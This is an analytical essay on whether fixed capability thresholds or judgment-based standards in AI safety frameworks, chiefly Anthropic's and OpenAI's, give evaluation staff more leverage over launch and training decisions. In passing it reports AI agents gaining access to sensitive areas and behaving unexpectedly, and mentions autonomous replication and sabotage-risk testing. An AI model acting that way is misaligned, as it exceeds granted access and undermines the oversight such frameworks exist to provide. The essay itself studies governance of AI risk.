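# Fixed Triggers and Judgment-Based Standards in AI Safety Frameworks: Which Gives Safety Staff More Leverage?

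## Safety frameworks, the people who apply them, and two ways to write a rule

A safety framework is a policy in which an AI developer links dangerous capabilities of its models to safeguards and to decisions about training and release. Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, published the first version of its Responsible Scaling Policy in September 2023. OpenAI, which develops ChatGPT, calls its framework the Preparedness Framework. The companies write these documents themselves and aim them at rare, very large harms. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025), for instance, covers "severe harm", which means death or grave injury to thousands of people, or economic damage in the hundreds of billions of dollars.

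Suppose a company worries that its next model could break into computer networks. Under its framework, the company must add stronger safeguards once a model "can break into a well-defended corporate network without human help". A described level of dangerous ability that triggers such a duty is called a capability threshold. Before the launch, the evaluation team tests the model on twenty practice networks, and it gets into thirteen. The team had agreed beforehand to treat ten as a warning. But nobody was watching the practice networks for intruders, as a real company's security staff would, so the score alone doesn't settle whether the model has reached the threshold. An advisory group weighs the score against the other evidence and decides that it has. The official decision that a model has or hasn't reached a threshold is called a determination.

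The framework now calls for a filter that blocks requests for help with attacks. Testers whose job is to beat the filter get past it four times in 300 attempts. The head of evaluations wants two more weeks to fix it. The launch is scheduled for Thursday, and the chief executive decides whether to delay it.

Real companies face this kind of decision more than once per model. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) describes separate safeguards for the stages of research, deployment inside the company and deployment to the public.

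### Who advises and who decides

Under OpenAI's 2025 framework, staff run automated tests on every covered model and compile the results into a report for the Safety Advisory Group. This group of leaders from different parts of the company judges what the model can do and whether the safeguards are good enough, then makes a recommendation. The chief executive, or someone the chief executive designates, makes all final decisions, including whether to accept any remaining risk. A board committee can review those decisions, and the board may reverse them.

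Under OpenAI's text, the group is far from holding a veto. Leadership chooses its chair and appoints its members for one-year terms. Leadership can also make decisions without the group's participation, since the group has no power to "filibuster".

Any OpenAI employee can raise a concern about a possible violation and ask for a summary of the test results and of the group's recommendation. In February 2026, Anthropic revised its policy on reporting and retaliation and added a way for staff to ask informally whether something might be a violation (Anthropic, 2026). Since April 2026, Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust, an oversight body outside management, has been able to request outside review of the company's risk reports, and it approves the reviewers.

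So staff normally advise and leaders decide. OpenAI proposed an exception in its September 2026 guidelines for training runs. According to IT之家's *OpenAI提出前沿AI训练安全指导原则* (2026), a Chinese news report, senior managers should review the safety argument for a run, and each of them should be able to veto the run. These reviewers include the head or vice-president of research, the safety lead and the chief scientist. The report says OpenAI had begun to put the proposals into practice and expected to keep adjusting them. The veto would let one safety executive stop a training run, but the people who do the testing would still be advisers.

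### Leverage

The head of evaluations needs leverage before Thursday, which is the ability to get leaders to make a different decision than they otherwise would. She has it only if the launch date moves because of her. Formal authority is the right to decide, and she would have it if the launch needed her signature. Voice is the ability to be heard. She can write a memo, speak at the meeting or file a concern, but the launch may still go ahead on Thursday.

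Formal authority and actual influence don't always go together. A safety officer with a veto has little influence if they never dare to use it. An engineer with no formal power may still win a delay because the company can't risk that engineer resigning.

Leverage is also hard to see from outside, because it depends on what leaders would have done anyway. IT之家 reported that in late September 2026 OpenAI announced a pause in training its latest models, after a growing number of reports of AI agents gaining access to sensitive areas and behaving unexpectedly. The announcement doesn't show whether safety staff persuaded reluctant executives to pause, which would be leverage, or the executives already wanted to.

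### Rules and standards

Legal scholars have long debated when to use rules and when to use standards, a choice much like the one that writers of safety frameworks face. "Speed limit 55" is a rule, and "drive safely" is a standard. *Rules Versus Standards* (Kaplow, 1992) distinguishes the two by when their content is set. Lawmakers decide what a rule requires before anyone drives, whereas an official or a court decides what a standard requires afterwards, when judging whether a particular driver was driving safely on a particular road.

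Somebody has to decide what safe driving is, and Kaplow's analysis is largely about who does that work and how often. Lawmakers do it once when they write a rule, whereas under a standard each driver has to guess and each court has to work it out again. Rules therefore tend to be more efficient when the same situation comes up constantly, and standards when situations are rare and unlike one another. Model releases are harder to classify. They are rare compared with car journeys, and every new model differs from the last, which favours a standard. On the other hand, OpenAI gave its faster pace of releases as a reason to rely more on automated tests.

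In the invented case, the company could have written "no release if the model gets into more than ten of the twenty practice networks". Or it could have written "no release unless the risk is acceptably low". The version with the number has its full content on the day the company adopts it. With the other, the company finds out what "acceptably low" means in the week of the launch. (The analogy with traffic law is loose here. A court judges a driver who has already driven, and the court is not the driver. A company applies its standard before release, to its own model.)

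Schauer (1991), in *Rules and the Rule of Law*, cared more about power than about cost. A police officer whose job is to ticket everyone who drives faster than 55 miles per hour can measure speeds, but she has no say over which speed is unlawful or which speeders to excuse. If she is told to "ensure safe driving" instead, she can decide both. Schauer's *Thinking Like a Lawyer* (2009) gives a real example from Montana, which for a few years replaced its numerical speed limit with a requirement to drive in a "reasonable and prudent" way. This gave police officers and traffic judges the discretion to decide what the phrase meant. The state's supreme court eventually found it too vague to support criminal penalties.

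Schauer argues that it can make sense to follow a rule that sometimes produces silly results, because officials with the power to correct those results make mistakes too. A minimum driving age of sixteen, for example, keeps some careful fifteen-year-olds off the road and lets some reckless adults onto it. But if following the rule produces six errors in a thousand cases and free judgment produces ten, the rule is the better procedure, even though its six errors are easy to point out. The rule has this advantage only if officials follow it even when it looks wrong to them. An official who drops it whenever it seems to miss its purpose is treating it as only a rule of thumb. Schauer also allows for a middle position, in which officials follow the rule unless they have a very strong reason not to.

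Whether something is a rule, then, depends on how people treat it as well as how precisely it is written. Schauer argues that if an institution may set a rule aside to serve the rule's purpose, it is not a rule for that institution. If the chief executive may waive the ten-network limit whenever the model seems safe enough, the limit binds the evaluation team but nobody above it. Schauer also thinks that rules are of little use when one person both makes and applies them, and become essential once different people hold those roles. This is uncomfortable for AI companies. Under OpenAI's 2025 text, for example, the advisory group recommends and leadership decides both on releases and on changes to the framework. The board's power to reverse decisions separates the roles somewhat, though much less than a legislature is separated from a traffic officer.

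### Four features of a condition

A condition in a safety framework has at least four features that can vary independently, and whether it is written as a number or a phrase is only one of them. Arguments about frameworks often overlook this and treat fixed conditions as strict and judgment-based ones as lax.

A rule is more precise the less judgment people need to tell whether its condition holds. Precision is separate from timing, and *General Characteristics of Rules* (Kaplow, 2012) treats the amount of detail in a legal command and the moment when someone supplies it as two different characteristics. A number in the text doesn't guarantee precision. One of OpenAI's thresholds for AI self-improvement is met when a model causes a generational improvement in a fifth of the time that equivalent progress took in 2024, and keeps this up for several months. Somebody still has to judge what counts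 as a generation and how much of the speed-up the model caused. A fixed trigger, or bright line, is a condition, set in advance, that people can check with little judgment and that calls for a stated action.

The burden of proof determines which side loses if the evidence is inconclusive. "Release unless the evaluation team shows that the model is dangerous" and "hold unless the product team shows that it is safe" are equally vague, but they lead to opposite results when there is real doubt. OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* (2026) puts the burden on those who want to proceed. It argues that the company should require structured safety documentation before continuing any frontier run of reinforcement learning, a form of training by trial and reward. The ideal is a safety case, a structured, evidence-based argument that a system is safe enough for a stated use. Judging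 a safety case takes a great deal of discretion, but if nobody can make one, the run doesn't continue.

Such doubt is common. In February 2026 Anthropic determined that its model Claude Opus 4.6 had not reached a threshold for automating AI research, but conceded that ruling it out took assessments "more subjective than we would like". The company still published a report on the model's sabotage risk, as it had promised to do for models clearly more capable than an earlier one. Because of that promise, publication didn't depend on settling whether the model had reached the threshold.

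The severity of the consequence also matters. *How to Do Things with Standards*, an essay in legal theory, notes that both the "if" and the "then" of a norm can be precise or vague. An exact "if" has little effect when the "then" is weak. OpenAI sets "indicative thresholds" for its automated tests, which are scores fixed in advance, but crossing one only informs a judgment that the advisory group makes on all the evidence. The company's Critical threshold for cybersecurity has a vaguer condition and a stricter consequence. It covers a model that can find and exploit unknown flaws in "many hardened real-world critical systems" without human intervention, and both "many" and "hardened" are open to interpretation. The prescribed response is to halt further development until OpenAI has specified adequate safeguards. That is about as strict as a framework can be, although OpenAI decides when it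 has specified enough. In *Path to Astra*, of September 2026, the company judged that its model Astra was its first to meet this threshold and that it needed stronger safeguards.

Finally, conditions differ in how easily leaders can amend them. Anthropic's early policy required it to repeat its tests every three months. In its first yearly review, Anthropic reported that it had finished one round three days late. A fixed limit is useful because people can see a breach like this without any expertise. Anthropic explained that the extra days had made for better tests and that the risk was minimal, and the new version of the policy extended the interval to six months. This may well have been sensible, but it also means that the limit's precision protected it for about a year. By the end of May 2026, Anthropic had issued eight versions of the policy, four of them since that February. *OpenAI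 is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* (Constantin, 2026) reported in August that OpenAI was also rewriting its framework, after Astra came close to the Critical threshold.

Critics of the newer, more flexible frameworks tend to argue that fixed triggers give safety teams something to invoke, while overall assessments return discretion to leaders. The legal theory supports this only under certain conditions. A standard gives discretion to whoever applies it, and AI companies have usually arranged for that to be the leadership. If a safety officer applied a vague standard, with the burden of proof on those who want to launch, she would hold the discretion herself. A fixed trigger is worth invoking only if crossing it has a consequence and leaders can't quickly rewrite it. A fair comparison therefore keeps the burden of proof, the consequence and the ease of amendment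 equal. The question is then whether the head of evaluations has more leverage when she can point to thirteen networks out of twenty or when she can argue that the risk is not yet acceptably low.

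## How a fixed trigger can strengthen a safety team's hand

Suppose the company had adopted the limit of ten practice networks and the model got into thirteen. A junior evaluator could object by citing only the score and the limit, which anyone in the company can check, without having to show that the model is dangerous. If the policy said only that the risk must be "acceptably low", the same person would have to convince senior, busy people that success against unguarded practice networks is evidence of what the model could do against guarded real ones.

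It takes no expertise to see that a score is over a fixed limit, so the evaluator's colleagues notice the breach at about the same time, and each knows the others have too. Under a vaguely worded standard, five people might each privately doubt the launch and assume the other four are comfortable with it. That's harder to assume when everyone has read the score and it is over the limit.

Somebody then has to deal with the breach. A chief executive who launches anyway is setting aside a limit that the company adopted, and people will want to know who approved that. Under the vague wording there is nothing to set aside. A chief executive who launches has simply judged the risk to be acceptably low, which is what the policy asked for. The two launches could be equally reckless, but only the first involves an override with a name on it. (The number doesn't create the record by itself. The company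 also has to make people write down their waivers.)

A numerical trigger also makes it less risky for an evaluator to object. The evaluator can ask the company to follow its own policy, rather than having to tell the chief executive, as under the vague wording, that the chief executive's judgment is wrong. The evaluator's career is then less likely to depend on being right about the model.

These steps are plausible, but there is little direct evidence for them from inside AI companies. The closest is Anthropic's account of its own policy. In February 2026, the company wrote that it had hoped the policy would act as an "internal forcing function", and credited it with pushing the company to build better filters for content related to chemical and biological weapons. By this account, a written requirement can prompt a large organisation to act. The account is weaker evidence for numerical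 triggers in particular, since Anthropic also found that its preset capability levels were much more ambiguous than it had expected.

### When subordinates get their way

Aghion and Tirole's *Formal and Real Authority in Organizations* (1997) explains why people without the right to decide often get their way at work. It distinguishes formal authority, which is the right to decide, from real authority, which is effective control over the decision. A boss can always overrule a subordinate, but usually won't if the subordinate knows much more and wants roughly the same things, for fear of picking something worse.

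In their model, a boss and a subordinate both investigate a set of projects. The boss learns how good the projects are with probability *E* and the subordinate with probability *e*, and each can raise their own probability by working harder. If the boss finds out, they pick the project they prefer. If only the subordinate finds out, the boss approves whatever the subordinate recommends. The subordinate therefore controls the decision with probability (1 − *E*)*e*, despite having no formal right to make it. The boss investigates harder when the stakes are higher and when the boss and subordinate want different things.

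The chief executive has little reason to investigate which test the head of evaluations should run next, and will probably take her advice. But a launch involves a great deal of money, and the two of them may weigh a two-week delay very differently. In the model, bosses form their own view under those conditions, so her expertise gives her the least control over the decisions she would most like to change.

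Urgency also works against the head of evaluations. Aghion and Tirole find that a boss with little time is more likely to rubber-stamp a subordinate's proposal, which gives the subordinate more control. But the subordinate in their model is proposing a project, as the product team is in launch week, while the head of evaluations is proposing a two-week delay. Their model also assumes that a boss who knows nothing does nothing, since a badly chosen project could do real damage. When a launch is already scheduled, a chief executive who learns nothing lets it go ahead. A fixed trigger helps by changing that default, so that once the score is over the limit, the AI model stays unreleased unless somebody acts.

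Aghion and Tirole also distinguish hard information, which the other person can verify instantly and at no cost, from soft information, which amounts to a suggestion. "Thirteen out of twenty" is hard, and "the filter isn't ready" is soft. In most of their model this makes no difference, because a boss who knows nothing follows the recommendation either way. It should matter more when the boss would rather not follow it, as in the launch. (The score is hard information only about the score.)

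Aghion and Tirole also explain why a subordinate might withhold information that would make the boss's own investigation easier. Sharing it makes the boss more likely to find and choose the project that is best for the boss, so the subordinate does better by keeping quiet when the two want very different things. They warn that anyone who measures real authority by counting how often bosses overrule people has to correct for self-censorship, since people don't bother to propose what they expect to be rejected. If an AI company's leaders have never overruled its safety staff, the staff may have enormous influence, or they may have stopped making proposals they expect leaders to reject.

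A boss with many subordinates can encourage them by building a reputation for overruling them only in important matters. Fixed triggers could make such a reputation easier both to build and to lose, because people can count the overrides. But a major launch is an important matter, so the boss could overrule the head of evaluations on one and still keep that reputation.

### Control that moves with a signal

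*An Incomplete Contracts Approach to Financial Contracting* (Aghion and Bolton, 1992) studies a wealthy investor and an entrepreneur with no money. The investor cares only about financial returns. The entrepreneur also gets private benefits, such as the satisfaction of running the firm, so the two may disagree about what to do when the business changes.

*Financial Contracting* (Hart, 2001) illustrates the problem with an entrepreneur who owns a tenth of a project's cash flow and gets a private benefit worth $100 from keeping it going. If closing the project would save $200, closing is better overall, but the entrepreneur would keep it going because closing would bring them only $20 and lose them the $100. The investor would close it. If closing would save only $80, continuing is better overall, but the investor would still close it. Each of them should therefore have control only in some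 circumstances.

*Financial contracts and contingent control rights* (Vauhkonen, 2003) explains why an investor and an entrepreneur can't write a contract that makes control depend directly on a project's quality. Both eventually see how good the project is, but neither can prove it to an outsider. They can, however, tie control to something that outsiders can verify and that tends to go with quality, such as short-term profit. If the signal is bad, the investor takes control, and if it's good, the entrepreneur keeps control. Hart describes similar terms in real contracts, citing a study by Kaplan and Strömberg of 213 venture capital investments in 119 companies. Some of these contracts gave investors control of the votes or the board if earnings or net worth fell below a preset level.

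In a model by Yerramilli (2011), an investor and a manager can write a contract that ties control of a firm to a performance measure that matches the firm's true condition only imperfectly. Both already know how the firm is doing, so the measure gives them no new information. It is useful because a court can verify it, which is why verifiability matters more than accuracy here. Without this arrangement, the investor may threaten to close a healthy firm to get a larger share, and the manager may refuse to close a failing one without a payoff.

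The head of evaluations and the chief executive may likewise have read the same test report. A more accurate report won't help the head of evaluations much if the chief executive can reply, "I read it differently." She needs something that a board member or outside reviewer can check without first deciding whether she or the chief executive is the better judge of AI risk. Suppose her judgment is right nine times in ten and the ten-network limit seven times in ten. Her judgment is the better guide to whether the model is dangerous, but the limit lets a board member tell whether the chief executive has ignored a warning, which her judgment doesn't. Accuracy still matters to some extent, since Vauhkonen notes that such a contract is useful only if the signal correlates closely enough with the truth.

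There is good evidence from corporate lending that crossing a written limit can change what a company does. Many loans have covenants, which are conditions the borrower must meet, such as a minimum net worth. *How Does Financing Impact Investment?* (Chava and Roberts, 2008) used a regression discontinuity design, which compares cases just on either side of a cutoff. It found that companies' capital investment fell sharply after a violation, when creditors used the threat of demanding early repayment to intervene in management. The fall was concentrated where conflicts of interest and information problems were relatively severe. *Creditor Control Rights, Corporate Governance, and Firm Value* (Nini, Smith and Sufi, 2012) found that between 10% and 20% of US nonfinancial firms reported a violation each year from 1996 to 2008. After violations, firms spent less on investment and acquisitions,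 and chief executive turnover rose.

But a creditor's power comes from being able to call in the loan, and the covenant only determines when the creditor may do so. A safety team has no comparable power unless a board, a regulator or the prospect of resignations gives it some.

Bolton (2014), in *Corporate Finance, Incomplete Contracts, and Corporate Control*, recalls that the entrepreneur in the first version of the model had no private benefits but was more optimistic than the investor about risky investments. (Colleagues advised dropping this because economists weren't ready for two departures from orthodoxy in one paper.) That version is a closer analogy to an AI company whose leaders sincerely think their AI model is safer than the evaluators do. It is also less encouraging, because the entrepreneur tries to keep control where opinions differ most and is willing to give it up where they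 differ less.

If AI leaders write their triggers the same way, they will accept limits mainly when they would have stopped anyway. Such triggers could look strict and still give safety staff almost no leverage. Bolton also suggests that disagreement may grow as a venture's prospects improve. In an AI company, the most commercially promising model may well be the one that worries the evaluators most.

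### A worked example

The argument so far doesn't establish how good a fixed trigger has to be. The numbers below are invented and only illustrate what that depends on.

Consider only models that really are dangerous, and suppose at first that somebody on the safety team always objects. Under the rule, an objection succeeds with probability 0.8 if the score is over the line, and with probability 0.05 if the score is below it. Under the standard, an objection succeeds with probability 0.3 whatever the score. Let *q* be the share of dangerous models that score over the line. The overall chance that an objection succeeds under the rule is then

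0.8*q* + 0.05(1 − *q*) = 0.05 + 0.75*q*.

This is greater than 0.3 only if *q* is greater than one third, so the rule does better only if the line catches more than a third of dangerous cases. That isn't a demanding requirement, but a poorly chosen test could fail it.

Now suppose that objecting hurts the person who does it, so staff object only when their chance of success is above 0.4. Under the standard, the chance is always 0.3, so nobody objects. Under the rule, staff object when the score is over the line and stay quiet when it's below, and they stop a share 0.8*q* of dangerous models.

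| Share of dangerous models over the line | Stopped under the rule, if staff always object | Stopped under the standard, if staff always object | Stopped under the rule, if staff need a chance above 0.4 | Stopped under the standard, if staff need a chance above 0.4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 20% | 30% | 16% | 0% |
| 33.3% | 30% | 30% | 26.7% | 0% |
| 50% | 42.5% | 30% | 40% | 0% |
| 80% | 65% | 30% | 64% | 0% |

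A fixed trigger that catches only a fifth of dangerous models is worse than a judgment-based standard if staff always speak up. But if staff speak up only when they expect a decent chance of winning, the trigger stops 16 of every 100 dangerous models and the standard stops none. Outsiders might even see less conflict at the company with the standard, because nobody there ever objects.

The result depends heavily on the 0.4 figure. If staff were willing to speak at anything above 0.25, the standard would again stop 30% of dangerous models, and the rule would have to catch more than 37.5% of them to do better. A company could get that result without any numeric limit by making it safer to object. The example is therefore partly an argument for fixed triggers and partly one for protecting people who object.

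The figure of 0.05 matters as well. Suppose a score below the line made no difference to how leaders heard an objection, so that it still succeeded with probability 0.3. If staff always objected, the rule could then never do worse than the standard, and it would do better whenever the line caught anything at all. In this example, the rule's whole disadvantage comes from the drop from 0.3 to 0.05. (The example also leaves out safe models that score over the line. If that happened often, leaders would probably take crossings less seriously, and the 0.8 would fall.)

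### What the number takes away

The drop could happen if, for example, the model gets into nine networks, one below the limit of ten. Suppose the head of evaluations has watched it come close on four more, and suspects that another week of work on the prompts would get it in. The chief executive would have to consider this evidence if the standard were "acceptably low", but under the rule the product team can answer that everyone agreed on ten.

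She is now asking the company to depart from its policy, and her colleagues can see that the model passed. If she wins a delay and turns out to be wrong, the record will show that she asked for it. So the visibility, the written record and the appeal to policy, which helped the junior evaluator when the score was thirteen, work against her when it's nine. Knowing this, she may well say nothing, and the leaders, who might have listened, may never learn about the four near misses.

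An inconclusive test doesn't always lead a company to proceed. Anthropic wrote that its models now passed most of its quick biology tests, so it could no longer argue strongly that the risk was low, though the tests didn't show that the risk was high either. It applied the stronger safeguards anyway. But in that case, no result clearly placed the models below a limit. When a model scores just under an agreed limit, the people who want to launch it can cite that result.

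A numerical trigger can also make the safety expert less important. In Aghion and Tirole's model, a subordinate has real authority because she knows things her boss doesn't. If a test score alone determines the decision, the chief executive can read it without the expert's help. The expert still runs the test, but she loses some of the influence she had because she understood it.

The same economics suggests that she would then learn less, because in the model a subordinate's effort depends on how likely her knowledge is to determine the decision. Aghion and Tirole argue that giving subordinates the right to decide makes them work harder to become informed, because nobody can overrule them. A rule that leaders follow to the letter should have the opposite effect, though Aghion and Tirole don't analyse this case. If only the score counts, she has little reason to find out why the AI model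 failed on the remaining networks, or whether it would fail again next month. The company then pays an expert but uses very little of what she could discover, and it loses the information that would show the limit is in the wrong place.

Aghion and Bolton's contracts largely avoid this waste because the signal determines only who decides. An investor who takes control after a bad year can still keep the project going. Under the ten-network rule, the score determines the decision itself. Under OpenAI's 2025 framework, the score determines neither, since the chief executive decides either way. To copy the contracts more closely, a company could move the launch decision from the chief executive to a committee of the board when the score is above ten. The committee could then hear everything the head of evaluations knows. This would not help her at a score of nine, because the chief executive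 would still decide.

The remaining objection is that the leaders who wrote the rule can rewrite it. An entrepreneur can't remove a clause from a financing contract without the investor's agreement, but leaders can usually change a safety framework without the safety team's. In February 2026, Anthropic introduced a roadmap of safety measures whose targets it described as public goals "rather than being hard commitments". In *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, the commentator Zvi Mowshowitz objected that the company was abandoning many earlier commitments, including one not to go ahead if that would be dangerous. Anthropic argued that some of its higher requirements might be impossible for one company to meet alone.

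According to *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis by the AI governance research organisation GovAI, another of the company's reasons was that the old policy discouraged it from declaring that a model had reached a threshold, because the consequences would be so severe. If that's right, making a trigger stricter can make leaders less willing to admit that a model has set it off. They have less room to deny it when the trigger is a score anyone can read than when it is a judgment. The temptation remains, though, and Hart notes that an entrepreneur may manipulate the accounts when a particular result would mean losing control.

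Still, rewriting a rule usually takes longer than ignoring an argument, and for a single launch the extra time may be enough. The ten-network limit won't delay a Thursday launch if the chief executive can change it on Wednesday, but if a change needs a board vote and a month's notice, the head of evaluations gets her two weeks.

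## How the frameworks moved from set tests to overall assessments

Anthropic had issued nine versions of its policy by July 2026. OpenAI replaced its first framework in April 2025 and announced in August 2026 that it was rewriting the replacement. Over these versions, both companies moved from tests and ratings fixed in advance towards overall assessments of risk. The early frameworks had very few numbers that could stop a launch, so it is only partly right to describe this change, as people often do, as hard numbers giving way to soft judgments.

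Anthropic gives its reasons in a changelog at the end of its *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026). OpenAI has given a shorter explanation. In February 2025, OpenAI (2025) said it was revising its framework, including the risk thresholds, after a year of testing, expert advice and new research. When the new version came out in April, Fortune (2025) reported that the company would no longer rule out releasing models that presented more than a "medium risk".

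| Company and date | Old wording, in outline | New wording, in outline | Stated reason |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, October 2024 | Tests specified in advance | An affirmative case that the model is far enough from each threshold | Set tests can miss new risks or be too cautious, and the best tests change too often for the board to approve them in advance |
| Anthropic, October 2024 | Full testing at least every three months | Full testing after six months of accumulated improvements | The shorter interval made teams put frequent tests ahead of better ones |
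| Anthropic, October 2024 | A sixfold safety buffer, and 1% of computing power spent on elicitation | Informal estimates of future ability, and as much effort as an adversary would make | Specific methods go out of date, and nobody can yet say how big the buffer should be |
| Anthropic, October 2024 | Autonomous replication triggers stronger safeguards | Autonomous abilities are a "checkpoint" that prompts more testing | Ability at the level first chosen didn't call for those safeguards |
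| Anthropic, February 2026 | No training or deployment unless safeguards keep risk acceptable | Company plans, with separate recommendations for the whole industry | If one developer stops and the rest carry on, the least careful set the pace |
| OpenAI, April 2025 | No release above "medium" risk after safeguards | No release of a High-capability model until safeguards have "sufficiently minimized" the risks | Lessons from testing, experts and research |

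### Anthropic's 2024 rewrite

Anthropic's 2023 testing interval fit within its safety margin. The company planned to retest a model whenever its effective compute (training computation adjusted for improvements in algorithms) had grown fourfold, and it intended the tests to give a warning while the model was still a sixfold increase away from being dangerous. A model that only just passed could therefore grow fourfold before its next test and still be short of the danger point by a factor of 1.5 (6 ÷ 4). The three-month limit dealt with improvements that need little computation, such as better tools and prompts.

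This arithmetic requires knowing how much more dangerous a model becomes with each increase in computation, and nobody knew that. Anthropic more or less conceded this in 2024, when it wrote that the science of evaluations wasn't mature enough to predict the right buffer. If an evaluator had invoked the sixfold figure before then, an executive could have asked her how she knew that her test was six times below the danger point rather than two or twenty, and she wouldn't have had a good answer.

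The 2023 policy's closest equivalent to the invented ten-network limit concerned autonomous replication, a model's ability to copy itself onto other computers and keep running without human help. Anthropic planned to test its models on a set of relevant tasks, and completing half of them would have been enough to require the company's stronger safeguards. In October 2024 Anthropic turned this trigger into a checkpoint, at which it would test further and speed up its work on safeguards. Anthropic said it had chosen the original trigger to have some threshold in place while it learned more about the threats.

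That explanation is believable, since a first guess made in 2023 could easily have been too cautious. But a company would probably write something similar about a limit that had become inconvenient, and the changelog contains no test results that would help an outsider tell the difference. In Anthropic's favour, the same revision added a threshold for models that can significantly advance AI development.

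Requiring an affirmative case was a bigger change than adding the checkpoint, because it put the burden of proof on the people who wanted to proceed. In the invented case, this helps the head of evaluations when the model gets into nine practice networks, because someone has to explain why nine is far enough from the threshold. But she is worse off when the model gets into thirteen, because the product team can dispute what that score means.

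The company also gave up a protection when it rejected having its board approve evaluations in advance. It considered this less practical because its most accurate tests changed so often. Advance approval would be a real nuisance for people who design tests, but it would also make it hard for an executive to swap a hard test for an easier one in launch week, whether the test produced a score or called for a written judgment.

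In March 2025 Anthropic withdrew another commitment of this sort. It had promised to define the tests for its next safety level by the time it developed models at the current one, and it now promised to reconsider all its thresholds whenever it upgraded its safeguards. It argued that dangerous abilities don't come grouped in neat levels, which seems right. Even so, people who write a test early can't know which answer will suit the company, whereas people who write it late may already have seen what the model can do. (A further revision in May 2025 narrowed the range of insiders that the company's security had to stop.)

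### The promise to stop

Anthropic's most severe commitment never included a number. Its *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (2025) described the policy as a promise "not to train or deploy models capable of causing catastrophic harm" without measures to keep risks "below acceptable levels". GovAI similarly describes the first version as committing Anthropic to pause development and deployment if it couldn't put adequate protections in place before its models reached the next level. Deciding what was acceptable or adequate took judgment, but if the protections fell short, Anthropic was committed to stopping. The 2023 policy made an exception only for an extreme emergency, such as a rogue state developing AI so recklessly that catastrophe was imminent.

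In February 2026 Anthropic removed most of that consequence. Its *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.0* (2026) separates what the company plans to do regardless of what its rivals do from what it thinks every developer should do, and Anthropic wrote that it couldn't commit to following the industry-wide recommendations unilaterally. The largest loosening in the policy's history therefore replaced one judgment-based standard with a weaker one, so the loss of fixed triggers doesn't explain it.

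Anthropic's main argument was that if a careful company pauses while others continue, it may lose its ability to do safety research, and the world may end up no safer. The company said this situation hadn't yet arisen but looked likely enough to prepare for. It also worried that it couldn't meet some of its future requirements. Its announcement cited a report on protecting models from theft, in which RAND, a US research organisation, describes a standard of security against the most capable attackers as "currently not possible". If a model sets off a trigger that requires something impossible, the company can only stop indefinitely or break its own policy.

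Anthropic also considered keeping the commitment but defining the higher safeguards so loosely that compliance would be easy. It rejected this option, writing that it would undermine the intended spirit of the policy. For safety staff, openly dropping the commitment was probably the better choice. An evaluator who wants to delay a launch is worse off with a meaningless requirement than with none, because the product team can show that it has met the requirement. With the commitment gone, she can at least point out that the company lacks a safeguard it recommends to the whole industry. Anthropic has to discuss such gaps in its published risk reports, but discussing them doesn't delay a launch.

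Anthropic had found its earlier round of stronger safeguards feasible at a reasonable cost, and it wrote that it was restructuring the policy "before we reach these higher levels". It kept its old commitment while doing so was practical and changed it when it expected that to end. This timing fits the worry, drawn earlier from Bolton's work on financing contracts, that leaders mainly accept limits they would have respected anyway. It fits equally well with a company that sincerely concluded that pausing alone would do harm, since such a company ought to announce the change early. We can't tell from the sequence of documents which explanation is right, but it does suggest that safety staff shouldn't have counted on the promise in the cases where it would have been hardest to keep.

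Anthropic still has two duties to delay, which depend on what its competitors do. Both duties apply to models it calls "highly capable", meaning those that cross its threshold for automating AI research. If Anthropic has "clear evidence" that no competitor will soon have such a model, it must delay as needed until it can make a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained, or until it no longer believes it has a significant lead. If it has "strong evidence" that every competitor with such a model can make a strong argument for safety, it must match or exceed those competitors' overall protection, and delay until it can.

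If the evidence about rivals is unclear, as Anthropic says it often will be, neither duty clearly applies, and the person who wants a delay loses the argument. To win, she would need to know a good deal about other companies' unreleased models, which is not an evaluation team's job. Under the October 2024 affirmative case, doubt about Anthropic's own model counted against going ahead. Both versions rely on judgment, but the earlier one helps a safety officer much more.

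The company has since softened this slightly. In April 2026 it added that it may consider pausing in other circumstances too, and version 3.4 contains the phrase "strongly consider". Staff can quote that phrase, but leaders can keep a promise to consider something just by discussing it.

Another clause resembles the financing contracts in which a signal moves control from one party to another. Anthropic may justify going ahead partly by arguing that its models add little to the risk that other companies' models already create. If that argument plays a major role in the decision, the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust must explicitly approve the risk report. Normally, the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer, who is in charge of implementing the policy, approve it alone. This requirement could help a safety officer a great deal by giving her a different audience, but only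 if somebody admits that the argument played a major role.

### OpenAI's ratings

OpenAI's first framework, released in December 2023, relied less on fixed triggers than it appears to. *OpenAI Preparedness Framework (Beta)*, an entry in the AI policy database AGORA, summarises it as limiting deployment or development according to levels of risk. The company rated each model low, medium, high or critical in four areas: cybersecurity, weapons of mass destruction, persuasion and autonomy. It did this both before and after safeguards. OpenAI wouldn't release a model if any rating after safeguards was above medium, or develop it further if any was above high.

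The decision followed mechanically from the rating, but choosing the rating from the evidence took judgment because the framework defined its levels mostly in words. Somebody had to decide whether a model with its filters switched on was still "high" or had come down to "medium". A head of evaluations who could persuade her colleagues to write "high" would have had a strong position, since anyone could see that the model then failed the condition for release. For the same reason, the product team would have had every incentive to contest the rating, so the fixed rule moved the argument from the release decision to the earlier choice of rating.

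The April 2025 version removed the risk rating given after safeguards. OpenAI wrote that it wouldn't deploy a model with High capability until it had "sufficiently minimized" the associated risks, and that a model with Critical capability would also need safeguards that did this during development. The change is a smaller reversal than Fortune's report might suggest, because the 2023 text already let OpenAI release a model with dangerous abilities if its safeguards brought the rating down to medium. But staff lost a named level that the remaining risk had to fall below. Before, an evaluator could argue that a model still matched the written description of "high" even with its safeguards. Now she has to argue that the company hasn't "sufficiently minimized" the risk, and the company can dispute what counts as sufficient.

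OpenAI's leaders already had the final say in 2023, subject to reversal by the board. But rejecting a recommendation was more awkward then if the rating was high, because they would have had to dispute the rating or break the rule. Under the 2025 version, as OpenAI described it, the advisory group recommends whether a model is "safe enough to deploy", and leaders can disagree without breaking a rule.

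OpenAI also stopped treating persuasion as one of the framework's tracked risks. Fortune reported that the company would handle such risks through its terms of service, by restricting the use of its models in political campaigns and lobbying, and by watching for violations after release. This may be sensible for political advertising, but an employee who thinks a new model is alarmingly good at manipulating people can no longer cite a persuasion condition in the framework before launch, and neither a fixed trigger nor a judgment-based standard gives her much leverage over a risk the framework doesn't cover.

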